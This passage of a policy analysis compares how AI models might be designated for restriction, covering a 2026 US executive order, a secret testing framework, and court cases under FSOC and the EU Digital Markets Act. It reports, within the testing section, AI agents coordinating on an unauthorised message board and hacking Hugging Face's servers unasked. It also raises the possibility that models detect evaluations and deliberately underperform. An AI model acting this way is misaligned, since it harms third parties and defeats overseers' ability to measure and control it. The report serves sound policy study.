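Any law that lets an official name a model without stating criteria could also let the official restrict one company's product while leaving similar ones alone, or use the restriction to bargain. While seeking the return of Fable 5, Anthropic offered the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to help test them, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended existing cooperation, and they may well improve safety. But no statute required them, and the full terms of Anthropic's agreement with the department are not public. A law could limit this kind of bargaining by requiring officials to state what a developer must fix, lift the order once the developer has fixed it, and test comparable models against the same standard.

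## The US process for designating models by classified tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by name. The order directs federal agencies to build a more regular process for designating models, based on tests. Officials measure a model's cyber capabilities, roughly how well it can attack or defend computer systems, and a model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention training compute. Participation is voluntary, at least officially, and the government has not published the detailed rules.

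### The text of the order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests and a method of scoring them. The Treasury shares this work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The Director of the NSA sets the threshold but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials, none of whom has a veto.

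The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
3. help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

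Earlier drafts of the order set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The 30 days in the order end when a model is released to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as ending with public release. The order sets no interval between the two releases, so the public might get a model the same day as trusted partners or months later.

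The order attaches no safety duties to designation. The government wants to examine covered models early, but it also wants defenders to have them. Section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could not rely on the order to sue if officials kept its model for 45 days, even though the order allows only 30. The order also gives the developer no right to reasons, a hearing or a later review of the designation.

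The licensing clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department based its June letter to Anthropic on export law, so the letter did not contradict the text of the order.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order expressly lets the Director set only the threshold and does not say who applies it to individual models. Still, few people outside the NSA could check a result when both the tests and the threshold are secret.

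### The case for measuring capability directly

A capability test measures danger more directly than compute does, because compute is linked to danger only through a series of loose correlations. If officials fear that a model can find and exploit software flaws, they can give it flawed software and see what it does, without knowing how the developer trained it. The test could therefore identify models that can fall below a compute cutoff, such as efficient models, small models distilled from larger ones, and models that improved sharply through reinforcement learning.

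A test can also clear a large but mediocre model. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, used far more compute than DeepSeek-V3 but scored well below it in the benchmark trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues. That trial did not test hacking, but it shows how much a ranking by performance can differ from one by compute.

Testers can account for inference too by letting the model reason for longer, giving it the tools a hacker would use and allowing it many attempts.

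A test result is also a better reason for a decision than a compute total. If the Commerce Department had been able to cite results from an established test, run the same way on comparable models, when it restricted Anthropic's models, it could at least have shown those results to a judge in private.

### Late, variable and narrow results

The main practical drawback is that a full capability test needs a finished model, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. By the time the model is finished, the developer has paid for the training and may already be using the model internally. To reduce this problem, the order lets developers ask about models "under development". But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing that late makes the results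 more relevant to the product customers will use, but it leaves less time to fix problems and doesn't address earlier internal use.

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. A model that breaks into a test server in 5% of its attempts will probably fail if it gets only one, but over 50 independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A real attacker may need only one success. The same model could therefore score above or below a threshold depending on how many attempts the rules allow.

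Attackers can also improve a model after the test. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an AI agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting level, using only the equivalent of eight hours on one advanced Nvidia chip. Testers can also underestimate a model by mistake, as happened when a token limit gave DeepSeek-R1 a misleadingly low score in the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers did not find the best way to use the model.

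A model may also perform differently because it recognises the test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. A model that can recognise a test could deliberately do worse on it, though the study does not show that any did. The NSA would have to make its tests realistic to reduce this risk.

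Chance also affects test scores. If a model solves half of a test's 40 separate tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The result would therefore not show with much confidence whether the model's true success rate was above a threshold of 55%. More tasks reduce the error, but hard, realistic hacking tasks take a lot of work to write.

Tests also become outdated quickly, which is why Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended revising theirs every six months. The NSA can update its tests without a public rulemaking, which is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act's procedure. But a developer that learned in June that its model fell below the threshold could not assume that it would still be below it in December.

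The order's tests also measure only one kind of danger, hacking. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify, even if biologists were worried about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, towards protection against external threats such as cyberattacks.

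Even for cyberattacks, ability is only part of the risk. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were still in internal testing. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. A hacking benchmark could have shown that these models were able to break into a server, but not that they would do so unasked. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

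### Secret questions and secret rules

A good reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers can prepare for published ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Meta wanted a high score, but a developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Published hacking tasks might also help attackers.

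That argument supports keeping the questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold. It is much weaker for the general method, such as which skills the tests measure, how many attempts a model gets and whether testers remove its safeguards first. The last point matters a great deal for a model like Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. While the method is secret, outsiders "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks", as Aya Ibrahim says in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

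The government has also reduced what it publishes about models in general. Officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its published reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the tests without publishing them. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but it could catch errors such as the one with DeepSeek-R1. The centres would be less independent of the government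 than of the developers, since the Defense Department already has contracts with them and the NSA is part of that department.

### What is known of the framework

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Uninvited companies did not learn what it contained.

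Most of what the public knows about the process comes from people briefed by officials. According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in reviewing the model. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, fewer employees may use it, and detailed logs must record who does.

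It is unclear how this definition relates to the NSA's threshold. A threshold based on test results could stay at a fixed level of danger, while "state of the art" changes whenever somebody releases a better model. A model that narrowly qualified in August might no longer be state of the art by December, although it would be just as useful to a hacker. "National security risks" could also cover more than the cyber capabilities in the order, and might let officials consider biological weapons. Companies that have read the full text may know how the definition and the threshold relate.

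Most surprisingly, the framework excludes open models, stating that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This seems backwards for security, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and no company can withdraw every copy. The exclusion could also give a developer near the threshold a reason to publish its model's weights, although the developer would then lose much of its control over sales.

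Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defends the narrow scope in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Hoefer argues that a scheme for voluntary cooperation before release was never suited to Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. That is a fair point about Chinese companies, but it does not explain why American open models are exempt. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the administration fears a few closed American companies dominating AI more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

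#### Attempts to obtain the text

The order makes the tests and the threshold classified, but not the framework, though it does not require the framework to be published. A White House official acknowledged to Axios on 3 August that the framework was unclassified, but said that the government did not have to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would receive the details. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

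Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarianism in the United States, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the framework's text, the list of participants and the legal basis. It did not ask for the classified tests or threshold. It sued four agencies on 1 September. A week later, a coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that members of Congress need the text because they are working on laws for the same models.

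On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. The lawsuit soon produced 132 pages of records from the White House science office, but officials had blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

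The two sides reached an agreement later in September. But in early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to Protect Democracy that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished three months after it was completed.

The secrecy affects developers unequally. A company inside the process has seen the rules and can ask about a model before finishing it, so it can predict reasonably well whether the model will qualify, while a start-up outside the process cannot tell whether its next model might. Customers and competitors do not know who the trusted partners are or how officials choose them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, publish criteria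 based on what an applicant does, since such criteria would reveal nothing about the tests.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an American developer could face conflicting demands, because the European Commission can require access to a model to evaluate it.

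### The claim that the scheme is a licensing system

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. He argues that the government's actions, taken together, have the same effect as a licensing law, which would require developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. No US statute requires such permission, and Conner does not claim that one does.

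The argument rests mainly on events in June and July. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic showed what could happen to a developer that released a model officials distrusted. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company had told the government who the partners were, and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day.

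The arrangement has critics on both the left and the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, had already called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, described it as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quotes.

The administration responds that the framework is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order supports this by ruling out reading the section as authority for a licensing requirement. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a statute, and expects that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But a company that agrees to a request has no mandatory order to challenge, and may not want to sue officials who will review its next model. Protect Democracy points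 out that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify", and that the government has named no statute as the basis for the framework.

Early access alone is weak evidence of coercion. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test major models before release. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. Companies may share models early because they value the government's help in finding flaws, or because they want to avoid blame for an attack.

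OpenAI's delay is stronger evidence, because the company said publicly that it would have preferred a different launch. The July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, is also stronger evidence. He mentioned his bureau's "tools" for dealing with companies that did not follow the voluntary process, which developers could reasonably understand as a threat.

Conner's description seems broadly right for the leading American developers of closed models in the summer of 2026. It fits less well elsewhere, since open models are exempt and Chinese developers need no approval. It is also harder to apply to the period since August, because both of the main examples came before the framework was complete and no case of officials using it to block a release has become public. The process is secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that officials have not blocked any releases.

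An openly mandatory system might treat developers better than this one, because a licensing law would normally set a standard, a deadline and a right of appeal, and a developer that receives an informal request has none of these. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center for American Progress article proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict such a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

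The choice of trusted partners needs similar controls. Conner imagines officials abusing it by secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but no public rule would prevent it.

### The White House accord

A third American arrangement involves no testing of models. On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred name for AI. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

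A company comes under the accord by signing it. Coverage is therefore predictable and requires no secret threshold, but the accord leaves out any developer that declines to sign, however dangerous its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the commitments are only "morally binding", although federal legislation could follow.

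The government has since set deadlines for the accord. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find that a company had broken its promises, but the accord would still rely on the company, its customers or the White House to act.

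## How courts have reviewed designation in finance and digital markets

No court has yet ruled on a decision to designate an AI model, so the best evidence of how judges treat such decisions comes from other industries. In the United States, a council of regulators can designate insurers and other non-bank firms for bank-like supervision. Only one firm has challenged its designation in court, and it won. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), officials use both numerical thresholds and their own judgment to decide which digital platforms face extra rules. The European Commission has won the cases that ByteDance, Apple and Opera brought against its decisions, although ByteDance has appealed.

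### A council that chooses firms one by one

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, two years after the government rescued the insurer AIG. Its ten voting members are the Treasury secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight other federal financial agencies, and an independent insurance expert. To designate a non-bank firm, the council needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, including the Treasury secretary. The firm then comes under Federal Reserve supervision and must meet stricter standards.

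Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which set up the council, a firm qualifies if its "material financial distress", or its size, activities or links to other firms, could threaten the country's financial stability. Members must consider ten factors, including how much the firm has borrowed, how important it is as a lender and how closely other regulators already supervise it. They may add any other risk-related factors they think appropriate. The listed factors are unweighted, like those in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act.

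In 2012 the council published guidance to make its choices more predictable. It would review a firm if the firm had at least $50 billion in assets and also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. The council would use these thresholds only to select firms for review. For the review itself, the guidance grouped the statutory factors into six categories. The council would estimate the damage from a failure using the firm's size, its links to other firms and the difficulty of replacing its services. It would assess how vulnerable the firm was to failing using its borrowing, its ability to meet sudden demands for cash, and its existing supervision.

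The council designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. Only MetLife sued, as Paul, Weiss (2016) notes.

### Why MetLife won

MetLife, the biggest American life insurer, learned in July 2013 that it had reached the final stage of review. The council designated it on 18 December 2014 by nine votes to one, with the insurance expert dissenting. The majority reasoned that if MetLife failed, firms with money at stake in it could suffer heavy losses, and a rushed sale of its assets could push down market prices.

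MetLife filed its complaint on 13 January 2015 and argued its case on 10 February 2016, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* page. Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation on 30 March 2016. MetLife had to show that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual American test for whether an agency had adequate reasons for a decision. Under this test, a judge may not replace the agency's view of a risk with her own.

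In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Collyer first compared the council's decision with its own guidance. The council had said it would assess how vulnerable a firm was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and considered what would follow. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives reasons, but Collyer found that this change was "neither acknowledged nor explained" (quoted in Lincoln Daily News, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*).

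Collyer also faulted the council's account of the damage. The council's guidance defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to significantly harm the broader economy. The council added up how much other firms had at stake in MetLife, but did not estimate how much they would lose or show how those losses would destabilise the market. According to Collyer, it asserted that significant damage could occur but "never explained how it would result".

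Her last objection concerned costs. The council maintained that the Dodd-Frank Act did not require it to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer disagreed, relying on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" had to consider cost. According to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, she reasoned that a council that ignores costs cannot know whether a designation does significantly more harm than good.

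MetLife lost on other points. Collyer accepted that it was the kind of company the council could designate, as Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) explains. She also did not find that MetLife was safe. The council could have tried again with a better analysis, but the government appealed instead. In January 2018, under a new administration, the government and MetLife agreed to end the appeal.

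As a result, no higher court decided whether the ruling was correct, and one trial judge's opinion is limited evidence of what other judges would require. The reasoning on costs is the most open to dispute, because the Supreme Court case concerned a different statute and Congress had not listed costs among the council's ten factors. The objection about unexplained changes of policy is stronger, since American courts generally require agencies to explain such changes.

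The council released the other three firms itself. GE Capital left in June 2016, after selling much of its business. AIG followed in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, after which no non-bank firm remained under designation. GE Capital's exit is the strongest case for the system, because the company had become smaller and less connected to the rest of the financial sector. The council released AIG and Prudential more because it had reassessed the risk, under a new administration that was more sceptical of designation.

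### Guidance that changes with the government

The council has since rewritten its guidance twice and proposed a third revision. Under the December 2019 guidance, the council had to address risky activities across the market first, and consider a single firm only if that did not work. It also had to estimate how likely the firm was to get into distress, and could designate the firm only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. In November 2023, under the Biden administration, the council dropped all three requirements.

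The U.S. Treasury announced that on 25 March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) voted unanimously to propose restoring much of the 2019 approach. In *Back to the Future* (2026), Debevoise expects the proposal to "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The council would have to consider the effects on economic growth, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. It could also tell a firm which steps would reduce the risk, which KPMG calls an "off-ramp" in *Financial Stability* (2026). The public had until 14 May to comment.

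The repeated changes partly reflect disagreement about whether officials should estimate the likelihood of a disaster or only its consequences. A financial firm can look sound until shortly before it fails, so a council that waits for signs of weakness may act too late. But a council allowed to assume failure could justify designating almost any very large firm. AI regulators face the same choice when they decide whether designation should depend on how likely someone is to misuse a model or only on the harm that misuse could cause.

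The 2023 guidance would have solved one of the problems in the MetLife case, because the council had openly changed its policy on assessing vulnerability. It would not have addressed Collyer's objection about costs. Published guidance also gives a company little long-term certainty if each administration replaces it.

### The numbers in the Digital Markets Act

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies with platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. To be designated a gatekeeper, a company must meet three conditions. Each condition has a numerical test, and if the company passes it, the law presumes that the condition is met. The table is based on the description in the EU General Court's judgment in Case T-1077/23 (2024).

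| Condition | When the law presumes it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
| An important gateway between businesses and their customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
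| An entrenched and durable position | User numbers above both thresholds in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all three tests must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its service is an exception. The Commission may reject weak arguments immediately. If the arguments seriously challenge a presumption, it can open a market investigation. It can also investigate and designate a service that falls below the numerical thresholds. The AI Act later used a similar combination of a presumption, a chance to rebut it and a power to designate.

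On 5 September 2023 the Commission designated six companies for 22 services, all of which exceeded the numerical thresholds. Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide-and-Seek* calls designation by these thresholds the fastest and least resource-intensive route.

### ByteDance and the difficulty of rebuttal

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. It received the Commission's preliminary views on 26 July, replied a week later and learned of its designation on 5 September. It had initially denied that TikTok had been large enough for three years, but accepted in court that the service exceeded every threshold. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number.

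The remaining dispute was whether TikTok was an exception. ByteDance argued that it was, because its EU revenue was low, its market value came mainly from China, and many TikTok users also used competing apps. It described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet. The General Court rejected these arguments on 17 July 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the judges noted that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram, even though competitors had copied its main features.

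ByteDance bore the burden of proof. It had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions were open to question, and raising doubts was not enough. It could use evidence other than figures, but the evidence had to relate directly to a presumption. The General Court therefore let the Commission disregard ByteDance's argument that designation would impose large compliance costs on a challenger.

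One of the Commission's mistakes was to claim that ByteDance had its own "ecosystem" of connected services without first letting it respond, which infringed the company's right to be heard. The judges still upheld the designation because the Commission had assumed in its other reasons that ByteDance had no ecosystem, and they found those reasons sufficient on their own.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. Courthouse News reports that the company accused the Commission of using the presumptions so aggressively that they caught fast-growing challengers. The Commission replied that the law was meant to stop platforms before they became untouchable. On 15 October Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal. He would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling", according to Schrepel (2026) in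 *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*.

Biondi argues that if a company meets this standard, the Commission has to open an investigation before rejecting its case, which gives companies a useful protection. Schrepel objects that the DMA still reverses the usual approach of competition law, in which the authority has the burden of proof. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the Court, which normally rules some months later.

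### iMessage and the services that escaped

Apple's messaging service iMessage also exceeded the thresholds, but Apple persuaded the Commission to open a further investigation on 5 September 2023. It ended on 12 February 2024 with a decision not to designate the service. People used iMessage less often and for shorter periods than they used the leading messaging services. Businesses hardly used it to reach customers. In 2020, its business feature carried less than 0.2% of conversations between businesses and customers on internet messaging services in the European Economic Area, according to Wolters Kluwer.

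The Commission also did not designate three Microsoft services after similar investigations. The search engine Bing had less than 5% of monthly queries on the major search engines in the EU, and the Edge browser accounted for 5.8% of page views in Europe. A service can therefore have millions of users and still matter little in its market. The AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users could likewise capture models that matter little in theirs.

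Wolters Kluwer finds the Commission's reasoning inconsistent. For example, Samsung won an exemption for its browser partly by arguing that users could easily switch and that the browser did not strengthen its other services, while the Commission rejected the same arguments from ByteDance. The General Court rejected ByteDance's complaint of unequal treatment because the Commission has to assess each case individually and ByteDance had not shown that the other services operated in comparable circumstances.

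Apple challenged the Commission's classification of iMessage as a type of service that the DMA could cover, even though it had won an exemption for iMessage. On 8 July 2026, the General Court refused to hear this complaint because the classification alone imposed no duties, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital services* (2026). In the same judgment, it upheld Apple's designation for the App Store and its iPhone operating system, iOS. By similar logic, an AI provider might be unable to challenge a qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel until the Commission made a binding decision.

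A competitor can also challenge a decision it considers too lenient. Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft Edge as a gatekeeper, arguing that Windows users have to go through Edge to download any alternative. The General Court rejected the challenge on 2 September 2026 and found that the Commission had been entitled to accept Microsoft's evidence, according to *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (Stanciuc, 2026). An AI developer's rivals cannot easily obtain such a ruling if they never learn that officials have considered its model.

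### iPadOS, designated below the numbers

Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, did not meet all the thresholds, but the Commission opened an investigation on 5 September 2023 and designated it on 29 April 2024. The investigation took eight months, against a target of 12 (Pinsent Masons, 2024). CDE Almería's *Commission designates Apple’s iPadOS as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act* describes it as the first such investigation and, at that time, the only one.

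The Commission did not have to interpret the law very broadly to designate iPadOS. *EU Commission designates iPadOS as gatekeeper* reports that iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users, and that its number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to grow. The Commission also found that Apple's connected products discouraged people from switching to other tablets, and that businesses could not easily give up such a large and valuable group of customers.

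The designation of iPadOS is the nearest equivalent to designating an AI model below the compute cutoff. iPadOS fell slightly short of one numerical threshold, but the Commission could still designate it after examining how people and businesses used it. However, iPadOS was a well-known product from a company that already had several designated services, which may not be true of an AI model below the cutoff.

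### What the judges required

The ByteDance and MetLife decisions both contained errors, but the DMA's presumptions had already established most of the case against ByteDance, so the company had to show why the normal result was wrong. The American council had to build its whole case against MetLife, and its errors affected the central question of whether the firm posed a threat. If the European Commission designated an AI model below 10^25 FLOP, it would be closer to the council's position. It could reduce the risk of losing in court by giving several independent reasons for the designation and letting the provider respond to all of them.

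Published criteria are useful to companies partly because courts can hold officials to them, which also gives agencies a reason not to publish any. Collyer could compare the MetLife decision with the council's own definitions, but nobody could check the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic in this way because it came without published criteria or supporting facts. A legislature that wants published criteria should therefore require them. Confidential evidence need not prevent a decision from being published. The court unsealed Collyer's opinion about a week after her ruling.

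The two courts treated costs in opposite ways, mainly because the laws were different. EU legislators had decided that a company above the thresholds should normally bear the extra duties, so ByteDance could not use the expense to challenge its designation. American legislators had left the council to decide which firms to regulate, and Collyer thought the council could not decide sensibly without considering costs. An AI law could avoid this dispute by stating whether officials must weigh the cost of each designation or whether the legislature has already done so.

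### Years in court and months between models

The table shows how long officials took to reach each decision.

| Case | Procedure began | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife, designated | July 2013 (final stage of review) | 18 December 2014 | 17 months |
| ByteDance, designated | 3 July 2023 (notification) | 5 September 2023 | 2 months |
| iMessage, not designated | 5 September 2023 (investigation) | 12 February 2024 | 5 months |
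| iPadOS, designated | 5 September 2023 (investigation) | 29 April 2024 | 8 months |

The courts usually took longer. MetLife waited 15 months after its designation for a ruling. ByteDance waited ten months, even though the General Court gave its case priority. Its appeal was still undecided three years after the designation. Opera's case ended more than two and a half years after the decision on Edge.

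AI developers replace their models much faster. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. If officials had started on the day Kimi K2 came out, an investigation as long as the iPadOS one would have ended after the release of Kimi K2.5. A case as long as ByteDance's, from notification to the first judgment, would have ended around the release of Kimi K3.

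A provider would therefore probably have to comply for most of a model's commercial life before any court ruled on the designation. ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its designation while its case was pending, but the court refused in February 2024, a month before the duties took effect. A court might overturn a wrong designation too late to help the provider sell the model, or overturn a wrong decision not to designate after the model was already in wide use.

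The DMA deals with part of this problem by designating a company and listing the services that count. This allowed the Commission to add iPadOS to Apple's existing designation, according to a later Commission document. An AI law could also designate a provider and add its new models to a list. A judgment about the provider would then still matter after the provider replaced the original model, although officials would need evidence about each new model before adding it.

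### Facts that are easier to check

Judges in these cases could take many of the basic facts for granted. MetLife had audited accounts, and ByteDance eventually accepted the Commission's figures for users and market value. Counting users is not entirely simple, but an annex to the DMA specifies the method. A model's capabilities are harder to establish because test results depend heavily on the testers' methods. A provider might dispute both the measurement and the conclusion that officials drew from it.

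In the MetLife case, the Financial Stability Oversight Council had reliable figures for the insurer's balance sheet but still had to predict how the company's failure would affect other firms. An AI regulator would have to make a similar prediction about how criminals or hostile governments might use a model, starting from less certain measurements. Judges often defer to experts on such questions, but Judge Collyer's ruling suggests that they may refuse to if the experts do not explain how the harm would occur.

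Harm from an AI model may also develop faster than harm to competition. A gatekeeper usually weakens competition over years, so the Commission could spend eight months investigating iPadOS and still act in time. Officials might not have that long to deal with a dangerous AI model whose weights were already public.
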